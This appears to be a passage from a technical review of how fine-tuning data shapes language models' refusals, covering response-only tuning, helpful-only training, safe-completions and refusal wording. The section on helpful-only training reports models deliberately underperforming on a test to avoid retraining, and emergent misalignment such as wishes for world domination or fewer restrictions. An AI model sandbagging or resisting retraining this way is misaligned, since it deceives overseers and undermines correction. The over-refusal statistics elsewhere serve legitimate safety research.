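The refusal experiment is the more important one for safety. An and colleagues added 100, 200 or 500 refusals from the safety data of Bianchi and colleagues to 1,000 ordinary responses. In the response-only condition, the model trained on this mix without any unsafe requests, and nothing in the data indicated when a refusal was appropriate.

If the model had learned only how common refusals were, it would have refused safe and unsafe requests equally often. With 100 added refusals that would be 9% of all requests, and with 500 it would be 33%. Gemma-2-9B did something quite different:

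| Gemma-2-9B, trained on Alpaca responses without requests | No added refusals | With added refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate on unsafe requests | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| False refusal rate | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The model refused most unsafe requests and answered most harmless ones, although it had seen no examples of the difference. However, its refusal rate on harmless test prompts rose by 15 percentage points, to almost a third.

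The numbers allow a rough check of what the refusals taught. Suppose they only made the model more willing to refuse in general, multiplying the odds of a refusal by the same amount for every request. The odds of refusing an unsafe request went from 0.42/0.58 to 0.88/0.12, which is about a tenfold increase. A tenfold increase on the harmless prompts would have taken the false refusal rate from 17% to about 67%:

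$$\frac{0.17}{0.83} \times 10.1 \approx 2.07, \qquad \frac{2.07}{1 + 2.07} \approx 0.67$$

The actual rate was 32%, so the training made refusals more likely mainly for unsafe requests. The 67% is only a rough prediction, because the calculation ignores differences among unsafe requests and among harmless ones, but the gap between 67% and 32% is too large to dismiss.

Gemma's selective refusals have two possible explanations. An and colleagues argue that the model had already learned to recognise unsafe requests in pre-training, and learned from the refusals how to respond to them. The other explanation is that the refusals describe the requests. A refusal such as "I can't explain how to break into a house" contains the request almost word for word, so deleting the request removes very little information. Hewitt and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation for LIMA's ordinary answers, but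 LIMA contains very few refusals. Repeating the experiment with refusals that never mention the topic, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", would settle the question. If Gemma still refused mostly unsafe requests, its knowledge of them would have to come from pre-training.

Gemma-2-2B is a clear exception to the main result. After training on 500 refusals without the requests, it refused only 45% of unsafe requests. When the training data included the requests, it refused 90%, so it could learn when to refuse but needed request-refusal pairs to do so. A model with 2 billion weights may be worse at distinguishing unsafe requests, and training on pairs may teach it what pre-training did not. The experiment included only one model of this size, so the result could also be particular to Gemma-2-2B.

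The effect of an extra hundred refusals also varied with the model and with which ordinary responses made up the rest of the mix. A developer can't expect the same number of refusals to produce the same refusal rate in another model.

### Refusals that were there before the training

Gemma-2-9B refused 42% of unsafe requests with no added refusals, so nearly half of its final refusal rate predated the experiment. This raises the question of where that initial behaviour came from.

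Part of the answer is that base models already refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Gemma 2 9B (the model An and colleagues used), Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the original LLaMA 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, and their fine-tuned chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. Kissane and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of each reply, so they probably missed some.

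They also recorded each model's internal activity on 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and took the average difference. This difference is a direction in the model's internal space, which other researchers had already linked to refusals in chat models. When they added the direction to the base models' activity, the models refused more than 88% of harmful requests, but they also began to refuse harmless ones. When they removed it from the Gemma and Qwen base models, those models almost stopped refusing. A direction taken from the chat version also worked on the base version. For these two models, fine-tuning seems to strengthen a mechanism that pre-training had built. This supports An and colleagues' explanation without relying on any training on refusals that could have leaked the requests.

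However, Gemma and Qwen may have learned to refuse from other assistants. ChatGPT's replies have been common on the web since late 2022, so a base model trained on recent web text has been trained on thousands of sentences like "As an AI, I cannot". If so, the refusals of pre-trained models come partly from other models' fine-tuning. LLaMA 7B is a useful check because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt. Many of those that the base model's own direction produced were what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model says that it doesn't understand or can't do the task. Removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing. They later found that Pythia 12B, an older and more openly documented model, refused only 13% of harmful requests.

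Small changes to the prompt also had a large effect on refusal rates. When Kissane and colleagues added a sentence describing a polite and helpful AI assistant before the request, Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100%, though many of the refusals were incompetent. They advise against taking the exact rates for base models seriously. The same caution applies to the 42% in An and colleagues' experiment, although tuning on ordinary responses should have made Gemma's format more stable.

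Contamination could also affect the basic result on response tuning, because many developers now deliberately include instruction data in pre-training. If a model has already seen many requests with their answers, it isn't surprising that it can learn from responses alone in fine-tuning. Both An's group and Hewitt's therefore considered OLMo, whose developers did not deliberately include such data. In Hewitt and colleagues' tests, response-only tuning worked as well on OLMo as on Llama-2-7B, which suggests that it doesn't depend on instruction data being deliberately added to pre-training. Results from these models can't rule out the influence of questions and answers that occur naturally in web forums, textbooks and interviews, and models may learn to match requests with answers from those.

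Developers can also make a base model safer before tuning by changing its pre-training data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a base model pre-trained on data prepared with safety in mind. It completed 11% of unsafe prompts, compared with 44% for a model with standard pre-training. The same 500 refusals could therefore have different effects on two base models of the same size. Reporting only the refusal rate after tuning, without the rate at zero added refusals, attributes the effect of pre-training to the training responses.

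### Showing the responses in a prompt

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so response tuning may teach the model more than the simple account suggests. An and colleagues tested this without changing the weights. They started with URIAL, a prompt from earlier research that makes a base model act as an assistant by showing it a few example requests with good answers. They removed the requests, kept the answers, and called the result URIAL-R.

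With a few example answers in the prompt, the base models responded to users' requests much as they did after response tuning. A handful of answers can't teach a model how to interpret thousands of possible requests, so this is good evidence that the ability was already present. Before starting a training run, a developer can also put three or four samples in a prompt to check, within minutes, how a base model will react to a certain style of response. This is only a rough guide, because a model can react differently to a few examples in a prompt than to hundreds in its training data.

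An and colleagues use response tuning to test a hypothesis about pre-training and don't recommend it for building assistants. Developers have little reason to use it for safety when the requests are available, because paired training did better in Hewitt and colleagues' comparisons, and for Gemma-2-2B it doubled the refusal rate. The response-tuning experiment does show that the responses alone produce much of the effect, at least in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The model picks up their style, and the mix of responses changes how often it refuses.

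### Removing refusals changes other traits

If adding refusals to the training responses makes a model refuse, then training it on compliant answers to harmful requests should make it stop. Developers do this deliberately to create helpful-only models, which are trained to comply with every request. They use them, for example, to find out how much a model knows about biological weapons when it doesn't decline to answer. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, studied what else changes when a model is trained to stop refusing.

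The researchers first examined existing models. Jinx, a helpful-only version of the Chinese model Qwen3-32B, complied with harmful requests as intended, but it also gave disturbing answers to harmless questions. Its answers suggested dangerous or criminal actions and sometimes expressed a wish for world domination. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 showed a milder form, and its answers typically expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could assist users better. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how these models were made, so the researchers couldn't determine from them what caused the changes.

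So Khursheed and colleagues trained their own. They took Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models and used SFT, followed by reinforcement learning, on examples of compliance with harmful requests. They added mathematics problems to preserve general ability. The models became compliant and picked up several other traits:

- They showed some emergent misalignment, which generally grew as training went on.
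- They often expressed regret when a user asked about a harmful answer that they had just given.
- They tended to agree with users who described delusions.
- They kept helping with harmful requests when the developer's instructions told them to refuse.

Although all the training data was in English, the Qwen models complied with harmful requests in Chinese too. They also became less likely to refuse questions on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, even though the training set contained no examples about those subjects.

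To check that fine-tuning in general wasn't responsible, Khursheed and colleagues repeated the SFT stage with the compliance examples replaced by the same amount of harmless data. The resulting models rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no serious misalignment, which is strong evidence that the compliance examples caused the changes. Unlike An and colleagues' work, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the responses, because the harmless data had different requests as well as different answers. Still, a developer training a model to comply or refuse chooses the answers, and here that choice affected how the model treated deluded users and described its own limits. The amount of misalignment also depended on which set of compliant answers they used.

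OpenAI had seen something similar in a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that it used only for internal tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this model sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject, and that further training on harmless data written by people made this more common. Harmless data did not create such problems in Khursheed and colleagues' control, but they started from models without the trait, so the two results don't conflict. Harmless data can apparently strengthen a trait left by earlier training.

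Khursheed and colleagues also ran the training on base models. After tuning on only harmless mathematics transcripts, the models followed instructions on other topics, much as Hewitt and colleagues had found with mathematics problems two years earlier. Some also often refused harmful requests, although no training example contained a refusal. Compliance training often produced more misalignment in base models than in finished assistants.

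Some of the side effects were avoidable. Khursheed and colleagues wrote a constitution, a document that describes how a well-behaved helpful-only model should act and why, and added conversations about it to the training data. They trained another version on synthetic documents based on the constitution as well. The new models complied just as readily but showed less misalignment and less regret, and were better at refusing when the developer told them to. They still often agreed with deluded users, even though part of the training was meant to prevent this.

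Training on the documents also had the side effect of making models more likely to give wrong answers on purpose in a simple arithmetic test where a high score could lead to retraining. The models wrote in their reasoning that doing well would get in the way of their goals. Sometimes nobody had given them a goal, and they made one up, such as being deployed.

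## Choosing what the model should say to an unsafe request

Khursheed and colleagues' compliance training changed much more than refusals, so developers have good reason to choose their training replies carefully. The four main kinds of reply to an unsafe request differ most on dual-use requests, whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, a user who asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry might own such a car or might want to steal one.

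| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't explain that, because the details could help someone steal a car." |
| Refusal with redirection | "I can't explain how these thefts work, but I can help you protect your car. Would you like advice on trackers and steering locks?" |
| Partial answer | "Thieves often relay the signal from a key inside the house, so the car unlocks as if the key were beside it. I won't go into the equipment, but a signal-blocking pouch for the key helps prevent this." |

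If a refusal gives a reason, a user whom the model has misunderstood can explain and ask again. Training on refusals that give reasons can also change how often a model refuses harmless requests. Redirection gives a car owner something useful without revealing anything about theft, but the model has to guess what the user needs, and advice about steering locks doesn't help a crime novelist. The partial answer helps the most people, but it is the hardest to write because somebody has to decide for each request how much detail is too much.

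### The case for plain refusals

Plain refusals have some advantages over more elaborate responses. The user knows at once that no help is coming. A reviewer can check thousands of refusals in an afternoon, whereas checking a partial answer about viruses may require a virologist. A stock refusal also contains nothing a criminal could use, even if the developer has misjudged which details are safe. Attackers can build on partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who offer a respectable pretext, start a general discussion and then push for materials and quantities.

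Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI argue for moving away from plain refusals but accept that refusal training works against openly malicious requests. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should still decline when a user writes something like "I want to blow up this building", even if the policy would otherwise allow the information. The researchers also consider the old all-or-nothing approach appropriate for early models such as the 2023 version of GPT-4, which did not reason before answering. It may still suit small models that can't reliably judge how much detail is safe.

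Refusal training works less well when the user's intent is unclear. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise. The other began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A model that can only comply or refuse will provide all the details if it wrongly judges the user's intent to be harmless.

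GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the innocent-looking version. It explained why, pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

### How OpenAI makes the training examples

GPT-5's reply came from a method that OpenAI calls safe-completion training. A safe-completion is a reply that gives as much help as the safety policy allows, where a plain refusal would give none. The method has two stages, SFT and then reinforcement learning. In the first, OpenAI makes examples by a technique called deliberative alignment, which it had already used for its reasoning models o1 and o3:

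1. Take a request and find its safety category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing. Each category has a written policy that separates safe replies from unsafe ones.
2. Add that policy to the prompt, with an instruction to consult it before answering.
3. Have a reasoning model write out its reasoning and then its answer.
4. Have a second model, which can also see the policy, discard examples with unsafe answers.
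5. Remove the policy from the prompt, and train on the original request, the reasoning and the answer.

In symbols, if $x$ is the request, $z$ the policy, $c$ the written reasoning and $a$ the answer, then

$$(c, a) \sim \pi_{\text{writer}}(\cdot \mid z, x), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(c, a \mid x)$$

The writer model's prompt includes $z$, but the trained model's prompt doesn't. The trained model has to learn the policy's contents to assign high probability to reasoning that cites it. Afterwards it can apply the policy without a long document in every prompt. The method also makes the policy easier to change, because the developer can edit the document and generate new examples.

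The instruction in step 2 determines which kinds of reply end up in the data. For o1 and o3, the writer had to choose between complying and refusing. For safe-completions, the writer has three options. It answers directly if the request is harmless, and gives general guidance without operational detail if the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it. If no part of the request is safe to fulfil, it declines politely and must also give a brief reason and an alternative.

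In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about paying for chewing gum and leaving the shop with earbuds hidden in a bag. In its reasoning, the model classifies this as a request for help with theft. It then declines, warns that hiding goods is illegal in most places, and recommends saving up for the earbuds. The advice is sound, but it's hard to imagine the user needed it. Redirection often has this problem when the user's purpose is plainly bad.

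Partial answers also require a policy that permits them. OpenAI's earlier rule on wrongdoing made the model refuse any request that looked too much like a search for advice or instructions. The new rule depends on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting help. The model may therefore answer a question about car thieves' most effective methods with a broad overview of commonly known ones.

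### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each of the model's final answers from 0 to 1. One gives a helpfulness score $h$, and the other a safety score $s$, which is 1 for full compliance with the policy, 0 for a severe violation and something in between for a mild one. The reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering good alternatives or a clear explanation of the refusal. Here are three replies to the question about keyless cars, with made-up scores:

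| Reply | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, including equipment | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Short overview and advice on protecting the car | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The overview gets by far the highest reward, so training makes replies like it more likely. The plain refusal gets almost as little reward as the full instructions. Training therefore strongly favors a safe and useful reply, but if the model can't produce one, training only weakly favors a plain refusal over a dangerous answer. Counting a well-explained refusal as indirect help reduces this problem, because the model can then always get some reward by declining well.

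The formula also allows some trading of safety for help. Suppose the model adds detail to the overview, which raises $h$ from 0.70 to 0.90 but lowers $s$ from 1.00 to 0.80. The reward rises from 0.70 to 0.72. In general, a change from $(h, s)$ to $(h', s')$ pays off when

$$\frac{h'}{h} > \frac{s}{s'}$$

A mild violation can therefore increase the reward if it makes the reply much more helpful, but a severe violation sets $s = 0$, which makes the whole reward zero.

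### What changed when OpenAI replaced refusals

Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other data, but one learned to refuse and the other to write safe-completions. The team also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. That comparison is closer to what users experienced, but the two models differed in many other ways.

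The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model labelled each prompt benign, dual-use or malicious, judged whether each reply was safe, and rated the safe replies for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

| User's intent | Safety, matched pair | Helpfulness of safe replies, matched pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
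|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

The safety gain on dual-use prompts matters most, because a choice between complying and refusing works worst on those requests. The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks. The scale gives a plain refusal 1 and safety education 2, so a model can gain a full point by adding a warning. Some of the "malicious" users may also have had good reasons for asking, since Yuan and colleagues say that their classifier tends to be cautious and labels some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

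In the matched pair, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal model on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. One would expect this from a reward that tolerates mild violations, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The extra failures were probably minor, because the safe-completion models' unsafe replies tended to be less harmful than those of the refusal models. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the matched pair were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

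OpenAI also had people compare replies to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing the company's policy or knowing which model wrote which reply. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other reply more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. Results were similar for GPT-5 Thinking and o3. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. These results make it unlikely that the gains are only a quirk of the automatic grader, although OpenAI was testing its own method on prompts that nobody else has.

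The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the fine-tuning examples, because Yuan and colleagues changed the examples and the reward together. They describe safe-completion training as mainly a change to the reinforcement learning stage. A third model, trained with the new examples and the old reward, would have separated the two effects. The experiments are good evidence for the whole method, but a developer who can only do supervised fine-tuning shouldn't expect the same gains.

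### What people think of being refused

OpenAI's reviewers compared answers to other people's questions. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to the user's experience. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had each person ask chatbots eight questions. Participants rated every reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration, giving 3,840 ratings in all.

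The researchers gave participants a motive for each question. When the question asked for classic jokes, the harmless motive was to collect them for a light-hearted book, and the malicious one was to find jokes that could offend certain people. GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply in advance: four that roughly match those in the first table, and full compliance.

Participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Partial answers came next, lowering ratings such as satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again less than half as much as plain refusals did. Refusals with a reason or a redirection fell in between, and those with a reason did slightly better, particularly for transparency. Ratings depended far more on whether the reply matched what the participant expected than on the motive.

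User satisfaction is clearly a poor guide to what a model should withhold, since people playing malicious users were also happiest when they got everything they asked for. It is more useful for deciding how to withhold it. Zheng and colleagues defined partial answers as replies that seem cooperative but are deliberately vague or incomplete, and that don't say the model is holding anything back. They call the effect an "illusion of compliance". OpenAI's safe-completions are different. GPT-5's reply about fireworks openly said what it would not provide, so in this study it would probably count as a refusal with redirection, a type of reply that did less well.

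Participants didn't have to use the answers, so some may have liked the vague replies because they didn't notice that anything was missing. A car owner who acts on a vague reply will eventually discover the gap, and may then trust the model less than if it had declined openly. The questions were also mild, and participants were playing a role in a single exchange. The study is good evidence that people dislike bare refusals of ambiguous questions, as earlier studies cited by Zheng and colleagues also found, but it is much weaker evidence about dangerous requests.

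Zheng and colleagues then tested nine language models, which gave partial answers less often than the other kinds of refusal. Reward models may be one cause. Of the six tested, including GPT-4o as a judge, most gave partial answers low scores, and several scored plain refusals higher when the motive was malicious. A developer could train a model to give good partial answers during SFT, then undo that training in the next stage by using an off-the-shelf reward model. OpenAI's reward avoids this by scoring safety and helpfulness separately.

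### Refusals based on crisis counselling

Someone who asks about self-harm may need more than a polite refusal. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote refusals based on methods that counsellors and crisis workers use. The refusals cover suicide and self-harm, substance use, weapons, violence and sexual crimes. Each has four parts: a supportive refusal, a small step to calm down or reflect, details of outside help, and a short, kind closing.

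The team wrote 14 such replies by hand and had a psychology expert review them. They matched the replies to 8,019 prompts from public safety datasets and used 7,019 of the pairs for training, an average of about 500 per reply. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote reasoning that would lead from each prompt to its reply. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the reasoning and the replies together. For comparison, they gave the original model a long system prompt that described the method and included examples.

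A larger Qwen model judged the answers to 500 new prompts, 100 from each subject:

| Model | Refused | Gave details of outside help | Psychological grounding (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, short generic prompt | 90.6% | 64.8% | 3.38 | 3.90 |
| Original, PsychoSafe prompt | 96.0% | 95.2% | 4.56 | 4.52 |
| Fine-tuned, short generic prompt | 100.0% | 99.8% | 3.86 | 3.37 |

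Fine-tuning made the model refuse and recommend outside help almost every time, but it also made the replies less relevant than the original model's. The model often reused the same crisis template regardless of what the user had said. It sometimes treated factual questions as emergencies, and it responded to some victims and witnesses as if they were planning violence. This probably happened because the training data paired thousands of prompts with 14 replies, all of them refusals. The model could lower its loss a great deal by memorising those replies, and it had no training examples where they didn't apply.

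The system prompt worked better, probably because the model could adapt the method to each message. However, the judge checked for features that the model had been explicitly prompted to include, such as details of outside help, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The judge also agreed only moderately with two human annotators on 50 answers (kappa 0.57 and 0.61). No one in distress took part, and Barmina and colleagues say they haven't shown any benefit to users.

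Results on prompts from other sources are harder to interpret. On SORRY-Bench, after the team removed prompts that were also in the training data, the original model complied with 17.1% of unsafe requests and the fine-tuned model with none. XSTest gave a very different picture:

| Model | XSTest safe prompts refused | XSTest unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no system prompt | 13.2% | 59.0% |
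| Original, PsychoSafe prompt | 24.0% | 78.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no system prompt | 3.6% | 17.0% |

Barmina and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model generalises poorly beyond the five subjects. But it complied with none of the requests in SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm, many well outside those subjects. The two tests used different automatic judges, and the one for XSTest was a small model with 7 billion weights. That judge may have counted some of the long, supportive template replies as compliance. If so, the fine-tuned model's measured refusal rates are too low in both columns, and it refuses more than 3.6% of harmless prompts. Reading a sample of the XSTest replies would show whether this happened.

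For now, the study is better evidence for varied replies than for or against psychological ones. A developer who wants psychological replies could use the long prompt to generate a different one for each request, then remove the prompt and train on the results, as OpenAI does with its policies. This would directly address the lack of variety, but Barmina and colleagues didn't try it.

### What published standards ask for

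Before writing any of these replies, a developer needs a standard for what makes a good one. OpenAI publishes its standard as the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

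Several of the Model Spec's core values affect the choice of reply. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. That leaves room for partial answers, since an overview of car theft has different consequences from a set of instructions. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model is doing, so the secretly vague answers that Zheng and colleagues' participants liked would be hard to defend, though an openly partial answer would be fine.

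Some kinds of supportive refusal can conflict with respect for human agency. In a passage quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" because this risks paternalism. The fine-tuned PsychoSafe model similarly responded to people asking factual questions as if they were in crisis.

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's equivalent document, a constitution for Claude, as emphasizing character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec remains a set of principles and rules of action. Rules have the advantage that a judge model can check training replies against them. A description of good character gives the writer model more freedom in cases that no rule anticipated, but makes it harder to tell whether a particular reply is wrong.

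A published standard describes how a company wants its models to behave, but they may behave differently. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the examples in the new version. Many have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so neither a reader nor a model can learn from them what to do in hard cases. A developer's training examples can have the same fault. Any policy would require refusing a bomb recipe to someone who announces a plan to use it, so a model learns little from that example about how much to tell someone who asks how thieves steal cars.

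## Wording the refusal

The wording of the refusals a model is trained on affects how many harmless requests it answers. Kim and Kim tested seven ways of writing the same 256 safety responses. The resulting Llama models answered between 39% and 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the usual way of writing a refusal gave the lowest figure.

### One refusal, seven versions

Most refusals contain a refusal statement, the stock sentence that declines, and a rationale, the reason the request is a problem. In the safety data of Bianchi and colleagues, which Kim and Kim used, 1,922 of the 2,163 responses open with a refusal statement followed by a rationale.

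Kim and Kim had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct put each response into this standard format, with one refusal statement and at least two sentences of rationale. The model then edited the result into six other versions, changing as little as possible. The table shows this for one training request, "Research ways to make counterfeit money", with a simplified response.

| Version | Training response |
|---|---|
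| Statement and rationale (statement first) | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Counterfeiting is illegal and carries heavy penalties. It also hurts the shops that accept the notes. |
| Statement in the middle | Counterfeiting is illegal and carries heavy penalties. I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. It also hurts the shops that accept the notes. |
| Statement last | Counterfeiting is illegal and carries heavy penalties. It also hurts the shops that accept the notes. I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
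| Statement only | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
| Rationale only | Counterfeiting is illegal and carries heavy penalties. It also hurts the shops that accept the notes. |
| Request-specific rationale | Making counterfeit money is illegal and carries heavy penalties. Making counterfeit money also hurts the shops that accept the notes. |
| Generic rationale | This kind of behaviour is illegal and carries heavy penalties. It also hurts other people. |

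The ordinary rationale keeps the original wording, which names the requested action in only some responses. The request-specific version names it wherever possible, and the generic version never names it.

Kim and Kim mixed each version with 1,024 general examples from Alpaca and fine-tuned four pre-trained models on the mix, with identical settings.

### What the wording changed

The table gives results for two of the models. The MaliciousInstruct columns show harmful compliance, where lower is better. The XSTest and OKTest columns show the share of harmless look-alike prompts that the model answered, where higher is better.

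| Training responses | Llama: MaliciousInstruct | Llama: XSTest | Llama: OKTest | Mistral: MaliciousInstruct | Mistral: XSTest | Mistral: OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Statement in the middle | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Statement last | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Statement only | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
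| Rationale only | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Request-specific rationale | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Generic rationale | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Removing the refusal statement had the largest effect. Llama's false refusal rate on XSTest fell from 61% to 29%, and to 20% when the rationale also named the request. These differences are far too large to be chance, even on a test of 250 prompts. Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and four more models with 2 to 72 billion weights showed the same pattern. For those four, Kim and Kim compared only the versions with and without a statement or rationale.

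Moving the statement away from the start also helped. Putting it last achieved about two thirds of the gain from removing it in Llama, and less than half in Mistral.

A rationale did little good when it came after the statement. Llama answered more harmless prompts after training on bare statements than after training on statements with reasons. This is probably because a model writes one token at a time, so it has already refused by the time it gets to the reason.

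Rationales are longer than refusal statements, so length could have caused the difference. To check, Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, which made the responses about as long as the refusal statements (98 characters on average, compared with 89). Llama still answered 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and Mistral 70%. A developer therefore doesn't need to write long explanations.

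Changing the wording of the training refusals also reduced false refusals more than two existing methods that require no retraining. Kim and Kim tested SelfCD, which adjusts the probabilities of words as the model writes, and SCANS, which changes the model's internal activity. The Llama model trained on statements and rationales answered 39% of the safe requests in XSTest, which rose to 50% with SelfCD and 52% with SCANS. The model trained only on rationales answered 71% without either method. The methods also helped when the training data was better. With SelfCD, the model trained on request-specific rationales answered 86%, though its harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose to 9%.

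### How a fixed opening could cause false refusals

Kim and Kim describe a request $x$ as carrying two signals:

$$\phi(x) = \phi_{\text{sem}}(x) + \phi_{\text{surf}}(x)$$

Here $\phi_{\text{sem}}$ is what the user means and $\phi_{\text{surf}}$ is the pattern of words. "How do I kill a Python process?" has a harmless meaning but contains the alarming word "kill". The equation is only a way of thinking about the problem, since nobody has separated the two signals inside a model. Kim and Kim hypothesize that a stock refusal statement teaches the model to rely on the pattern of words.

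A model trained on refusals with a stock opening has little to learn beyond when to start with "I'm sorry", and words such as "kill" are often good enough cues for that. Refusals that give a rationale are harder to learn, because the model has to use the subject of the request to predict "Counterfeiting is illegal" after one request and a warning about metal in microwaves after another. This would also explain why request-specific rationales work better than generic ones.

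### Testing the explanation

Kim and Kim ran several tests of this idea, and some are much more convincing than others.

They began by measuring how certain each model was about the first token of its reply. Entropy is the standard measure:

$$H_1 = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of starting with token $v$. On AdvBench's unsafe requests, the Llama model trained on statements and rationales had an average entropy of 0.04, which is close to certainty. The rationale-only model's was 1.11, about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. That difference was almost guaranteed, because one model had learned a fixed opening and the other hadn't. The harmless prompts are more informative. The statement-trained model's entropy was 0.62 on ordinary AlpacaEval requests but only 0.25 on XSTest's look-alikes, so alarming wording alone made it much more certain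 how to begin. The rationale-only model showed no such drop (0.76 and 0.84).

To find out which words the models relied on, Kim and Kim blanked out each word of a request in turn and measured how much the entropy of the first token changed. They then sorted the most influential words by hand. For the rationale-only model, these words carried the meaning of the request in 78 of 79 XSTest prompts. For the model trained on statements and rationales, they carried the meaning in only 7 prompts, while in 48 they were risky words and in 24 they were irrelevant to the request. OKTest gave similar results. The difference is large, but the sorting involves judgement, and the method covers only the first token.

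Kim and Kim also put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale in the safety data, a phrase that neither refuses anything nor relates to safety. The share of XSTest's harmless prompts that Llama answered still fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with a real refusal statement. When a user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with the greeting thanked them and told them to call a plumber, while the rationale-only model explained how to use epoxy putty. Mistral, Gemma and Qwen also answered fewer XSTest prompts with the prefix, by 11 to 20 percentage points, although Qwen's result on OKTest barely changed. A further test could put the same greeting on the general answers too. If the drop comes from the link between the greeting and unsafe requests, it should disappear.

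If a fixed opening is the problem, varying it should help. Kim and Kim wrote 15 refusal statements in different styles, from formal to sympathetic, and spread them over the safety data. This gave mixed results:

| Model | One standard format: XSTest | 15 varied statements: XSTest | One standard format: AdvBench | 15 varied statements: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
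| Mistral-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

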